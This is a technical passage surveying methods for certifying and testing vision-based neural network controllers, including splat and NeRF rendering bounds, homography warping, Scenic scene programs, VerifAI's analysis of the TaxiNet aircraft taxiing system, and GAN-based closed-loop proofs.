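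AbstractSplat avoids sorting. For each pair of Gaussians *i* and *j*, it compares their depths and dims *i* by the factor 1 − aⱼ only if *j* is closer. For any fixed camera, the result is identical to the sorted program's. Over a range of cameras, the red Gaussian now appears only once as a source of colour, and its contribution is bounded between 0.3 and 0.6, which is the true range.

In Li and colleagues' small test, with three Gaussians whose coordinates each vary by ±0.3, the upper bound on the red value at one pixel fell from 0.6526 to 0.575. Sampling found a maximum of 0.574.

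But pairwise comparison can also give a looser bound than sorting. If both Gaussians in the example were white, the blended brightness would be 0.8 in either order. The program bounds "red is in front" and "green is in front" as separate comparisons, and with plain ranges both can be false at once. Neither Gaussian then dims the other, and the bound rises to 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, above full brightness. The sorted version would have given 0.9. This case is not rare, because real surfaces consist of many overlapping Gaussians of similar colour.

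Comparing every pair also takes a lot of computation, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of Gaussians. AbstractSplat processes the image in small tiles and the Gaussians in batches. On one forest scene, larger batches cut the running time from 256 to 91 seconds but roughly doubled GPU memory use, to about 21 GB.

### How tight the bounds are on whole scenes

Li and colleagues tested six scenes with between 56,989 and 878,217 Gaussians. They measured how loose the bounds were by the distance between the upper and lower bound of each pixel's colour. The greatest distance is √3, or about 1.73, because red, green and blue each run from 0 to 1. For comparison, they rendered images from randomly chosen poses and measured the spread of colours that occurred.

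| Scene | Camera movement (scene units) | Running time | Mean gap, bound | Mean gap, sampled | Largest gap, bound | Largest gap, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree stump | ±0.002 in position | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 | 1.53 | 0.41 |
| Garden | ±0.05 along one axis | 5 min | 1.10 | 0.08 | 1.73 | 0.83 |
| Airport | ±0.5 in position | 20 min | 0.64 | 0.07 | 1.72 | 1.27 |
| Pine trees | ±10 along one axis | 82 min | 0.41 | 0.18 | 1.73 | 1.37 |
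| Toy bulldozer | ±0.1 in position | 45 min | 0.85 | 0.31 | 1.73 | 1.69 |
| Toy bulldozer | ±0.3 radians about one axis | 138 min | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.73 | 1.67 |

In ten of their thirteen runs the largest gap was 1.73. At least one pixel in each of those runs had no constraint on its colour whatever. For the bulldozer this is nearly right, because a pixel at its edge really can change from dark to light. For the garden it isn't, since the sampled colours of the worst pixel spread over less than half that distance. The mean gap for the garden is the more serious figure. At 1.10, the bounds allow a typical pixel nearly two thirds of the maximum distance, about 14 times the spread found by sampling. (Sampling can miss extreme colours, so the true ratio is somewhat smaller.)

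Splitting the range of poses into more parts reduces the mean gap, but only slowly. For the pine trees, going from 100 parts to 200 lowered it from 0.47 to 0.41 and raised the running time from 48 to 82 minutes. All these images were small, at most 200 × 200 pixels.

Li and colleagues traced part of the looseness to long, thin Gaussians. One had a covariance matrix whose entries were known to within 0.004, but its determinant was so close to zero that an entry of the inverse ranged from 38 to 52. They retrained the bulldozer scene with a penalty on thin shapes, and the bounds became visibly tighter. Adapting the image source to the verifier in this way is reasonable if the retrained scene still matches the photographs, but the proof then covers the retrained scene and not the original.

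They also compared AbstractSplat with the interval images of Habeeb and colleagues, using splat versions of the same forest and street scenes. They report a speed-up of 2 to 14 times, although the smallest gain in their results was about 1.3 times. One street view took 105 seconds instead of 26 minutes. For camera movements of ±0.01 the mean gaps were similar, but at ±0.02 one forest view had a mean gap of 0.24 with AbstractSplat, against 0.05 with interval images. AbstractSplat usually gave tighter bounds on the worst pixel. It also handles rotations, which interval images don't.

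The conditions can include changes in the scene as well as in the camera. In separate tests, Li and colleagues varied the redness of two trees, moved the trees by up to a metre, and varied the opacity. In each test, the bounds contained every sampled result.

All of these bounds apply to images of the splat scene, which never matches the real place perfectly. *QuantileGS* (2026) addresses this mismatch using conformal prediction, a statistical technique whose bounds hold with a chosen probability rather than in every case.

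### From bounded images to labels and poses

The first version of AbstractSplat only computed bounds on the image. A follow-up with the same main title, *Abstract Rendering: Certified Rendering Under 3D Semantic Uncertainty* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025), also carries those bounds through a network, using linear bound propagation. For a classifier, the proof succeeds if the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

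In one example from Ji and colleagues, a camera circles an aeroplane, and the method divides the 360° into viewing angles at which the classifier, a ResNet, is provably right and angles at which the proof fails. They also applied the method to YOLO, which draws boxes around the objects it detects, and to GATENet, which estimates a pose. Their scenes contain up to a million Gaussians. They report that the bounds exceed those from sampled images by up to 3%, whereas in the earlier experiments the mean gap was 1.4 to 20 times the sampled one.

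The follow-up also covers *neural radiance fields*, or NeRFs. A NeRF stores the scene in a neural network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and an opacity. To colour a pixel, a fixed program queries the network at a series of points along the line of sight and blends the results. The learned part is larger than in a splat scene, but the camera geometry is still programmed.

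Blending along a ray has an advantage over blending splats, because the order of the points never changes. The ordinary formula uses the opacity of the front point many times over, once for its own colour and once for every point that it dims. Ji and colleagues instead start at the back and move forward, and at each point they replace the running colour *C* by

a c + (1 − a) C.

Each opacity now enters the calculation only once, which gives much tighter bounds. For the two white Gaussians, this calculation would give the true brightness of 0.8 if their order were fixed. However, the program must process the points one after another, which is slower.

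These proofs are open-loop. Li and colleagues named closed-loop verification as future work, together with bounds that keep the link between pixels.

A pose estimator often works from keypoints, which are recognisable landmarks on an object. In *From Decoupled to Coupled*, Luo and Liu (2026) verify a keypoint detector without a renderer. Their input set contains every weighted average of one photograph (of a parked aeroplane, for example) and several altered copies. They check the errors of all the keypoints jointly because the pose depends on all of them. A solver looks for a possible detector output that puts the keypoints outside the allowed errors, and if none exists, the detector is provably robust.

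Averaging images works for local changes, such as a patch of the picture darkening, but not for camera movement. The average of two views of a runway has two faint centrelines, while the view from halfway between has only one. An input set for a moving camera therefore has to come from the scene's geometry.

### Warping a photograph

For a flat object, that geometry is simple enough to apply to a real photograph, with no model of the scene at all. Two pictures of the same flat surface, taken from different poses, are always related by a *homography*, a mapping that takes straight lines to straight lines. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, use this to compute what a photograph would have looked like had the camera moved. The mapping is the 3 × 3 matrix

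H = K (R − t nᵀ / d) K⁻¹.

*K* holds the camera's focal length and image centre, *R* and *t* are the rotation and shift between the two poses, *n* is the direction perpendicular to the surface, and *d* is the distance to the surface. Because *t* is divided by *d*, shifting the camera changes the image of a nearby surface more than the image of a distant one.

Turning the camera to the side, known as yaw, gives a short example. Measure pixels from the image centre, with *x* to the right and *y* downwards, and let *f* be the focal length in pixels. After a yaw of ψ, the pixel at (x, y) takes its value from the original photograph at

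x₀ = f (f sin ψ + x cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − x sin ψ),

y₀ = f y / (f cos ψ − x sin ψ).

With f = 100, a pixel at (10, 20) and a yaw of 5°, this gives (18.9, 20.3). At 10° it gives (28.1, 20.7). As the angle grows, the source point moves across the photograph, and the pixel's brightness changes with what the point passes over. Durand and colleagues give an example with a traffic sign in which one pixel changes from black to white to grey within 10°. The source point usually lies between pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of the four nearest.

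### Making fitted lines sound

A verifier needs straight lines above and below that irregular brightness curve. The first methods for finding these lines handled movements in the plane of the image. Balunović and colleagues introduced the tool DeepG in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019). It bounds each pixel in terms of the parameters of rotations and similar changes. In 2024, Batten and colleagues got tighter bounds by using several line segments instead of one. Neither method could represent perspective, which makes the far end of an object look smaller as the object turns away.

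Durand and colleagues extended Batten and colleagues' procedure to homographies. The program samples the curve at several angles and fits a line just below the samples. The curve may dip below this line between two samples, so the program has to find the deepest possible dip to get a sound bound.

It does this with a Lipschitz constant for the difference between line and curve. Suppose the line is too high by 0.01 at 0° and by 0.02 at 1°, and this error can change by at most 0.1 per degree. Anywhere between the two angles, the error is then at most 0.015 + 0.05 = 0.065. If the program checks the midpoint and finds an error of 0.02, the limits for the two halves fall to 0.04 and 0.045. It keeps splitting until the largest limit is within a set tolerance of the largest error found, then lowers the whole line by that limit. The lowered line is a true lower bound at every angle, including those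 the program didn't sample.

Perspective is difficult to bound because finding the source point requires dividing by f cos ψ − x sin ψ. If this reaches zero, the source point goes to infinity and no Lipschitz constant exists. Durand and colleagues calculated that for yaw this happens only between 72° and 90°, far outside the angles they tested. They also showed that the steepest change can occur only at the ends of the range or at one other angle, so the program can find a valid constant by checking a few candidates. They compared their version with their reimplementation of the earlier method on rotations in the image plane, which both can handle. For rotations of up to 5°, their version took 99 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and the earlier method took 910. For 20°, the times were 531 and 891 seconds.

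### What the warped photographs show

Durand and colleagues took three sets of networks from the verification competition, for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), and 100 test images for each. They computed bounds for six camera movements and used the VENUS verifier to check whether the predicted label could change from the correct one.

| Camera movement | Digits certified | Photographs certified | Traffic signs certified |
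|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0–5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, 0–5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, 0–5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward, 0–1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways, 0–1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical, 0–1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

The results on the photographs were best for roll and sideways movement. Under the assumptions used here, these movements rotate and slant the image, and networks are often trained on such changes. The degrees and metres correspond only loosely to real camera movement, because the cameras are unknown and Durand and colleagues had to estimate a focal length.

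They attribute the low percentages to weaknesses in the networks. That is probably right for many images, but the table doesn't prove it. The pixel bounds also include pictures that no camera movement produces, and a wrong answer on any of those prevents a certificate. For the traffic signs, 178 of the 600 checks timed out without a result.

The share of certified digits falls from 76% for a yaw of up to 1° to 25% for 5° and zero for 10°. Durand and colleagues say the usual remedy is to split the range into smaller intervals, which would multiply the computing time. Computing the bounds alone took an average of 31 minutes per CIFAR-10 image on a laptop.

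A warped photograph also has gaps along its edges, where the moved camera would see things that the original didn't capture. The program has to fill these gaps with made-up pixels. For a yaw of up to 2.5°, 34% of the CIFAR-10 images passed with black borders and 42% with borders that mirror the picture. Mirrored borders made no difference for the traffic signs.

The last test used a network that detects whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot choose between landing and going around. It had no robustness training. Durand and colleagues could certify 16% of the test images for camera shifts of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°. By comparison, the taxiing task covers a 20 m range of positions and a 20° range of headings.

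The flat-scene assumption affects these two results differently. When a camera only rotates, no surface comes out from behind another, and the formula is exact for any scene, so the assumption doesn't explain the poor result for rotations. When the camera shifts, the formula holds only for points on the chosen surface. The runway and its markings lie on that surface, but anything that stands up from the ground would move differently in the image and might hide part of the runway. The warped image shows neither effect. Durand and colleagues therefore limit the method to mostly flat subjects, such as road markings, signs and the ground itself. Hu and colleagues can certify camera movement in scenes with depth, but they need a three-dimensional point cloud of the scene.

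## Scene programs and full simulators explored by sampling

Flight simulators and game engines can draw shadows, rain, traffic and worn paint, which the geometric camera models omit. Engineers who test vision systems with them often write a *scene program*, which names the objects in a scene and gives ranges, constraints and probabilities for their properties. Each run of the program picks one scene, and the simulator draws it. The program and the simulator together form an image source that a verifier can rarely analyze, so engineers explore it by sampling.

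### Reading a scene program

In *Scenic*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) describe a language designed for this purpose. They point out that placing 12 cars at random produces cars that face sideways or overlap, so a useful program must express both what normally holds and what varies.

Here is a short invented program for the taxiing task, in the style of Scenic 3. It omits the opening line that loads the definitions of aircraft and trucks. The first coordinate runs across the runway and the second along it, and a heading of zero points down the centreline.

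```
1  param hour = Range(6, 18)
2  param clouds = Discrete({'clear': 2, 'overcast': 1})
3  ego = new Plane at (Range(-8, 8), Range(0, 2000)), facing Range(-10, 10) deg
4  truck = new Truck at (Range(-30, -15), 1000)
5  require (distance from ego to truck) <= 200
6  require[0.75] abs(ego.position.x) >= 4
7  mutate truck
```

1. The time is between 6:00 and 18:00, with every moment equally likely.
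2. A clear sky is twice as likely as an overcast one.
3. The aircraft starts up to 8 m either side of the centreline and up to 2,000 m along the runway, heading within 10° of straight. The name `ego` marks the object that carries the camera.
4. A truck stands 15 to 30 m to the left of the centreline, at the 1,000 m mark.
5. The aircraft and the truck must be within 200 m of each other. Scenic rejects any scene that breaks this rule and draws another.
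6. In at least three quarters of the scenes, the aircraft must start 4 m or more from the centreline.
7. Scenic adds random noise to the truck's position and heading.

A reviewer can compare most of this with a written requirement in a few minutes, but must read the lines together. The distance rule restricts the aircraft's starting position to between about 800 and 1,200 m, although the aircraft's own line allows the whole 2,000 m. The noise on the truck is normally distributed, and so unbounded, which means the truck can stand slightly outside its stated range. The size of the noise isn't in the program. According to Scenic's *Syntax Guide*, the default standard deviations are 1 m along each horizontal axis and 5° in heading.

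Other defaults matter more. Scenic rejects scenes in which objects overlap, even if the program contains no rule against it. *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging* (Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2019) renders its images with the video game Grand Theft Auto V. In that setup, a program that doesn't specify the weather gets one of 14 kinds at random, including blizzards.

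Scene programs can also generate detail by rule, which is called procedural generation. In the Scenic tutorial, one line creates Martian terrain for a rover by adding 60 hills to flat ground. The line specifies the number of hills, but a reader has to run the program to see the landscape.

In the terms used so far, the ranges and constraints define the states and latents. The added probabilities determine which images a sampler tries and how often, but they don't affect a proof, because every image in the input set must pass.

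### What stays inside the engine

The program fixes where the truck stands, but its shape and paint come from the engine's stored models and textures. The engine's shaders, small programs that compute the colour of each pixel, determine how the truck's shadow falls and how "overcast" weather looks. Scenic can run the same driving program in two simulators, CARLA and LGSVL, which produces two different input sets.

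Engines can also depart from the program in ways that someone reading the program could not notice. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) observed in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* that X-Plane seemed to draw rain only when the rain setting was about 25% or higher, so a test with rain between 0 and 20% would use only dry images. Grand Theft Auto V added pedestrians that Kim and colleagues had not asked for and could not remove, and their car detector often mistook these pedestrians for cars.

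A verifier that bounds the images instead would need a sound rule for every operation in the engine. X-Plane and Grand Theft Auto V are commercial products without public source code. Even with the code, the verifier would need rules for shadows, reflections, weather and a physics engine, whereas CamVerif was already slow on plain coloured triangles. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) write in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* that such systems may be too complex to verify formally. The methods they survey only need to run the system and observe the result.

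### Searching for failures with VerifAI

Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, made the same choice so that their toolkit would work with the simulators that industry uses. VerifAI searches for failures in a loop:

1. A sampler picks values for the scene's parameters, often from a Scenic program.
2. The simulator runs the whole system from that starting point, with the network's outputs steering the vehicle.
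3. A monitor scores the run against a specification. The score is positive if the run satisfies it and negative if the run violates it.
4. VerifAI adds failed runs to a table, together with the parameters that led to them.

The score also measures how close a run came to failing. If a vehicle must stay within 1.5 m of a line, a run with a largest deviation of 1.2 m scores 0.3, and one that strays 4 m scores −2.5. Some samplers do not use these scores, such as plain random sampling and Halton sampling, which spreads its points evenly. Others use them to choose the next test. Cross-entropy sampling, for example, gradually shifts its draws towards values that gave low scores.

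In one of Dreossi and colleagues' tests, a simulated car had to change lanes before reaching some traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle. The search varied the positions of the objects, the colour of the vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. The network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed.

### The taxiing network in X-Plane

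Fremont, Chiu and colleagues applied VerifAI to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system for the taxiing task. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. For tests that started further out, the researchers relaxed this to coming within 1.5 m in the first 10 seconds of a 30-second run and staying there until the end.

Six parameters varied between runs: the aircraft's sideways position (up to 8 m from the centreline), its distance along the runway (up to 2,000 m), its heading (up to 30° off), the time of day, the type of cloud and the amount of rain. In more than 4,000 random runs, the system met the specification in 55.2%, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1%.

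Plots of the scores against each parameter showed where the system failed. It did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. It veered off the runway between about 1,350 and 1,500 m, because another runway crosses there and interrupts the painted markings. Its performance was erratic on clear afternoons, although the pictures were bright.

Fremont and colleagues suspected that the erratic behaviour was caused by the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the picture shortly after noon and is much fainter under cloud. They repeated the clear-sky runs with shadows switched off in X-Plane, which nobody could do on a real runway, and the erratic behaviour disappeared. They also replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading. Every run that had failed then met the specification, so the fault was in the network and not in the steering rule.

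A proof over position and heading alone, like that of Katz and colleagues, would cover the crossing only if the latents could reproduce it.

The researchers then retrained the network three times on new simulated images, each time with as many images as the original had.

| Training images | Runs that met the specification | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
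| Random draws from the test program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton draws from the test program | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra draws near the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

Part of this gain may come from training and testing on images from nearly the same program, an advantage the original network didn't have. With about 4,000 runs per network, the difference between 0.6% and 0.5% is only four runs. The last network still strayed several metres at the crossing, and it did worse than the other two retrained networks on the rest of the runway. In a separate attempt, further training with an additional 20% of images from the crossing lowered the success rate from 82% to 73%.

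Cross-entropy sampling found the weak spot without help, placing 79% of its draws between 1,400 and 1,600 m after around 1,200 runs against the first retrained network. Fremont and colleagues conclude that a 14% failure rate is clearly too high for a safety-critical system, and they describe TaxiNet as a prototype never meant for deployment. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) used a test track to check whether failures found in simulation also occur in reality.

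### Turning failures into rules

In the taxiing study, people found the causes by looking at plots. Kim and colleagues automated this step for a car detector. For each of four scenarios, they drew 950 images from a Scenic program and labeled each correct or incorrect based on the detector's missed and false detections. They then used standard methods, including decision trees, to find short rules about the scene that separated the two groups.

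In one scenario, a car sticks out over a striped traffic island. The detector handled 65.3% of the test images correctly, and 89.4% of those in which the car was more than about 11 m away. The rule for failures required the car to be within 8.84 m and to be a particular model, a park ranger's vehicle. Kim and colleagues added this rule to the program and generated 500 new images. The detector got 87.2% of them wrong, compared with 34.7% originally. They had not expected the detector to fail on nearby cars and succeed on distant ones.

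These rules describe tendencies, and one in ten images that satisfied the success rule still failed. Some rules also depend on the setup. The success rule in this scenario limited a map coordinate, and that limit corresponds to 11 m only for the fixed camera in that program. The method did worst in the scenario with the unrequested pedestrians, where its best failure rule raised the error rate from 27.7% to only 44.9%. The rules couldn't account for the pedestrians because the game didn't report their positions.

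### Following gradients through a renderer

Random sampling doesn't use the internals of the renderer or the network. A *differentiable renderer* computes both the image and how much each pixel changes when a scene parameter changes slightly. The chain rule then gives how much the network's output changes.

Suppose turning an object by 1° brightens one pixel by 0.02, and each extra 0.01 of brightness in that pixel lowers the score of the correct class by 0.05. The turn then lowers the score by 0.1 through that pixel. Adding up the effects of all the pixels shows which way to turn the object to make a mistake more likely. The search turns the object slightly in that direction, draws the new image and repeats the calculation.

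*Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to VGG-16, a standard image classifier, using 12 kinds of three-dimensional object. The classifier's accuracy was 98.6% on ordinary views and 48.5% on images from the most effective of three gradient searches. Thirty people named the objects in such images correctly 98% of the time.

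Simple sampling competed well with gradient-based search. With rotations of up to 0.75 radians (43°) either way, random draws lowered the accuracy to 58.2% and Halton draws to 27.4%. However, Jain and colleagues report that Halton sampling needed five times as many trials as gradient-based search to find an effective counterexample.

After retraining on images from the best search, the network's accuracy on the original network's counterexamples rose to 95.0%. A new search against the retrained network still lowered its accuracy to 87.9%.

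Gradient search treats the renderer and the network as a single function, as a verifier does, but a gradient describes only how the output changes near one scene. The method also needs a differentiable renderer, which excludes simulators such as X-Plane.

### What a run of successes proves

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) distinguishes whether a program ever fails from how often it fails. One counterexample answers the first question but gives no information about the failure rate. Sampling can bound that rate, even when no sampled run fails.

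Suppose the true failure rate is *r*. The probability that *n* independent draws all succeed is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−rn). If r were larger than ln(1/δ)/n, this probability would be less than δ. After *n* draws without a failure, one can therefore state with confidence 1 − δ that

r ≤ ln(1/δ) / n.

For 99.9% confidence, δ is 0.001 and ln(1/δ) is 6.908. Showing that the failure rate is at most 0.001 therefore takes 6.908/0.001, or 6,908, draws without a failure. With 30-second runs, that is about 58 hours of simulated taxiing. Lowering the limit on the failure rate to one in a million would take 6.9 million runs, or more than six years of simulated time. At 95% confidence, the formula gives a limit of roughly 3/n, a rule of thumb that *MCPA* (2019) illustrates with medical trials in which no participant suffers a side effect.

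The formula depends on neither the number of scene parameters nor the complexity of the engine. This is the main advantage of sampling over methods that bound pixels, which slow down or give looser bounds as scenes grow.

But the result limits the failure rate, not the worst case. Suppose the aircraft leaves the 2,000 m runway every time it starts within one particular 20 cm stretch. A uniform draw lands there once in 10,000 times on average, so 6,908 draws would all miss the stretch about half the time. The limit of 0.001 would still be correct despite these failures.

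The failure rate also depends on the distribution in the scene program, so changing the probabilities changes what the same number of successes means, even if every range stays the same. If the program draws times evenly between 6:00 and 18:00, about one twelfth of the runs start before 7:00. A failure rate of 0.001 over the whole day could then be a rate of 0.012 in the first hour, if all the failures occur in that hour, and an airline that taxis only at dawn would see the higher rate.

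The draws must also be independent. Cross-entropy sampling chooses each test based on earlier results, and Halton points follow a fixed pattern, so the formula doesn't apply when a search by either method finds no failures. An engineer who wants to use both such a search and the formula can search for failures first, repair the network, and then test it on new random draws.

Proof and sampling can be combined. If a verifier proves that the network is safe on conditions that account for 90% of the program's probability, sampling only has to show that the failure rate in the remainder is at most 0.01 to establish an overall rate of at most 0.001. That takes 691 draws from the remainder instead of 6,908 from the whole. Ray and Thakkar automate this division for ordinary programs with whole-number inputs. In their example, one solver call resolves inputs that account for 99.43% of the probability,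 and sampling concentrates on the rest. *ScenicProver* (2025) combines tests and proofs for systems described in Scenic, including a drone, to obtain lower bounds on the probability that the system behaves correctly.

### Programs written by language models

Scene programs are short and resemble ordinary code, so language models are well suited to writing them. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) compares models of different sizes at writing Scenic programs for CARLA, and *Chat2Scenic* (2026) lets the model look up reference material over repeated rounds. For *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous driving, researchers gave a model a summary of the language, several worked examples and a one-paragraph description of a collision. Most of the programs followed Scenic's syntax closely. The remaining errors mainly involved complicated spatial relations and the behaviour of moving vehicles.

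Spatial errors are hard to detect because the program may still run. Fremont, Kim and colleagues give an example of a mistake that a person could also make. To place a car within 5° of the direction of the road, one might write `facing Range(-5, 5) deg`. Scenic measures this angle from north, so on an east–west road the car sits across the lane. The correct version adds `relative to roadDirection`. Both versions compile and the simulator draws both without reporting an error, so the mistake is found only by comparing the result with the intended scene.

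When a language model edits a driving scenario, *PlannerForge* (2026) separately scores whether the new scenario contains the requested change and whether it runs in a traffic simulator. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) turns crash reports into Scenic scripts and compares an automatic count of traffic violations with counts by two human assessors. The counts agreed in most cases, which is useful evidence, but a reconstruction can contain the right number of violations and still misrepresent the crash.

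Automatic checks can remove many of the simpler errors. *GroundAct* (2025), a benchmark for language-model agents, analysed 2,100 generated scenarios and developed checks for problems such as mismatched names and objects that didn't fit their locations. The checks corrected 87.6% of the errors they detected. The study rejected 14.1% of the scenarios for logical contradictions that the checks could not repair, and passed the other 1,804 to human reviewers.

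Human reviewers should also question the ranges and probabilities. A request for "a wet morning at the airport" doesn't specify how much rain or which hours, so the model has to pick numbers. Any failure rate measured afterwards depends on those numbers, and no syntax check or test run can show whether they match the actual airport.

*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo et al., 2025) uses no scene program and instead gives the requirement directly to Flux, a text-to-image model. One requirement applies when a vehicle is within 10 m, in front and in the same lane. Flux at first produced images with oncoming cars and varying camera heights, but fine-tuning it on suitable driving images made the results much more consistent. A scene program can set the car's distance directly, whereas the effect of writing "within 10 m" in a prompt has to be measured afterwards. *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification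 and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (2023) similarly objects that GAN-generated scenes lack the specificity and control of a program.

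## Learned generators joined to the network under test

An engineer can also train a neural network to generate the images. The network learns the appearance of skid marks, clouds or faces from example pictures, so nobody has to model them by hand. The trained generator consists of the same kinds of layers as the network under test, so verifiers built for neural networks can analyse the two together.

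### How GANs and autoencoders make images

A *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates how likely each image in a mix of real and generated ones is to be real. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell real images from generated ones and the generator to make this harder. In a *conditional* GAN, both networks also receive the state, so a realistic image of a runway counts as fake if it shows the view from the wrong position. After training, engineers discard the discriminator and keep the generator, whose random inputs serve as the latents.

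A *variational autoencoder*, or VAE, learns to compress images and rebuild them. Its encoder maps an image to a mean and a spread for each of a few latents, and its decoder reconstructs the image from latents drawn from those distributions. The training loss adds the reconstruction error to a penalty that keeps the latents close to a standard bell curve. New draws from that curve therefore decode to plausible new images, and the decoder alone can serve as the generator. In a conditional VAE, the encoder and decoder also receive the state, which leaves the latents to describe everything else.

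GANs usually produce sharper images but miss some of the variety in the data, while VAEs tend to cover more of the variety but produce blurrier images, according to the summary of the field's experience in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, 2021).

### From sampling to proof

Joining a learned generator to the network under test produces one larger neural network. In the taxiing task, this network's four inputs are position, heading and two latents, and the verifier treats the 128 pixels of the generated image like any other hidden layer. The verifier needs no new rules for a generator made of matrix multiplications and ReLUs, whereas a splat renderer needed special bounds for its matrix inversion and sort.

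Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, joined a GAN to a classifier of handwritten digits. They defined robustness over all the images the generator can produce, whereas earlier work had used a finite list of test images. They could not fully verify the joined network, so they sampled the latents at random and looked for failures. The latents were noise with no physical meaning, so a failing value did not identify the conditions that caused the failure.

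In *Generate and Verify*, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) used a generator that takes a state as input, and they relied on proof instead of sampling. The network under test estimates a vehicle's distance to a lane marker from a 16 × 16 image, and the state consists of that distance and the vehicle's yaw angle. They collected 10,000 images in the driving simulator AirSim and trained the generator, a decoder, on pairs of state and image. The decoder has two layers of 64 ReLUs and a final layer that enlarges the result to 16 × 16 pixels.

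The property required every estimate to be within 0.25 m of the true distance. Serrano and colleagues divided the states into 400 cells and passed each to dReal, a solver that can also handle curved functions such as the sigmoid. It proved the property in 218 cells, found counterexamples in 56 and was inconclusive in the other 126. The run took 208 hours, with up to five cells processed at once. The counterexamples lay close to the line at negative yaw angles and about 3 m from it at positive ones. An engineer can use these counterexamples to decide what further training data to collect, without looking at any images.

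A second experiment masked part of the lane line in about half of the training images and left the width of the gap out of the state. A conditional VAE learned to represent the gap with a single latent, but only when the encoder's hidden layers were shrunk to 8 and 2 units. A larger encoder can also store the vehicle's position in the latent, so that changing the latent moves the line. A proof over all latents would then require the network under test to give the same answer for images of different positions.

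The property in this experiment was weak because the true distance varied by only 25 cm and the tolerance was 50 cm. A network that always output "0.9 m to the left" would have satisfied it in all 242 cells. The solver proved the property for the trained network in 89 cells and found counterexamples in 88.

### The taxiing proof

Katz and colleagues applied the same idea to a closed loop. They trained a conditional GAN with two latent variables on 10,000 X-Plane images of 8 × 16 pixels. Their generator was convolutional, which suits images but makes the verification problem large, so they wanted a small, plain ReLU network instead.

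When they trained such a network adversarially, it suffered from *mode collapse*, in which a generator's output varies little when its latents change. A few convincing images can be enough to fool a discriminator. Collapse is easy to overlook in verification because it makes proofs easier. The proof still covers every permitted latent, but those latents all produce almost the same image.

Katz and colleagues avoided the problem by *distillation*, which means training a small network to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. They trained the convolutional GAN in the usual way, then trained a four-layer ReLU network to return the same image for each combination of state and latents. The small network has a fixed target for every latent, so dropping the variety increases its training error. The proof applies only to the small network, so any detail lost in copying the larger one adds to the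 realism gap.

They also restricted both latents from between −1 and 1 to between −0.8 and 0.8, because some images near the ends of the original range contained artefacts. An artefact in the input set can make a proof fail because of an image that no camera would take. However, the restriction removes 36% of all latent pairs, including any that produce realistic images. A separate measurement, such as recall, is needed to find out how much real variety remains.

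The grid of 16,384 cells covered positions up to 11 m either side of the centreline and headings up to 30° either way, so each cell was about 17 cm by 0.47°. Katz and colleagues marked every cell from which the aircraft might leave the runway. Their guarantee for the other cells holds even if the latents change at each step, because the steering bounds cover the whole latent range. Some cells on the runway would have to be marked even if the network's estimates were perfect. For example, an aircraft 10 cm from the edge and heading 10° outwards will cross it before the steering rule can turn it back.

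To show that the controller steers the aircraft towards the centreline, they started from all states within 10 m and 10° of it and computed which cells the aircraft could occupy at each later step. The set shrank and stopped changing within 16 seconds, after which the aircraft stays in a small region around the centreline.

A flat-road camera model like Tiler's could produce an idealised runway with dashes. The GAN's advantage is that it also learned any skid marks and changes of light in the X-Plane images, to the extent that they remain visible in a 128-pixel image.

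### Composition and unrolling

That final region was larger than necessary. Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) identified two causes and reduced both in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*.

The first arises within a single step. The earlier method bounds the steering angle for a cell, then combines it with the cell's range of headings as if the two were unrelated. Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline, its heading error θ is between 0° and 1°, and the network's estimates are perfect. The steering angle is then −0.44θ, and at 5 m/s the heading changes by about that angle in one second. The new heading is therefore about 0.56θ, between 0° and 0.56°. Combining the ranges separately also allows a heading of 1° with no steering and a heading of 0° with −0.44° of steering, so the computed range is −0.44° to 1°.

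Cai and colleagues preserve the link by including the equations of motion in the composition. The verifier then bounds the next state directly as a function of the current one. When they added the equations as a last layer and used α,β-CROWN, the analysis failed because the first rough bound on the steering angle exceeded 90°, where the tangent becomes infinite. They succeeded with nnenum, which analyses ReLU networks exactly and keeps the relation between inputs and outputs. They replaced the nonlinear equations of motion with linear ones plus an error margin.

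The second cause is the rounding between steps. After each step, the method replaces the set of reachable states with every cell that the set touches, even if it touches only a corner. Cai and colleagues reduce this by *unrolling*. They chain the generator, controller and equations of motion together twice, bound the two steps as one large network, and round only afterwards. Each additional step adds two latents, so the two-step network has six inputs.

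| Method in the taxiing task | Cells reachable from one cell after two steps | Cells in the final region |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 55 | 661 |
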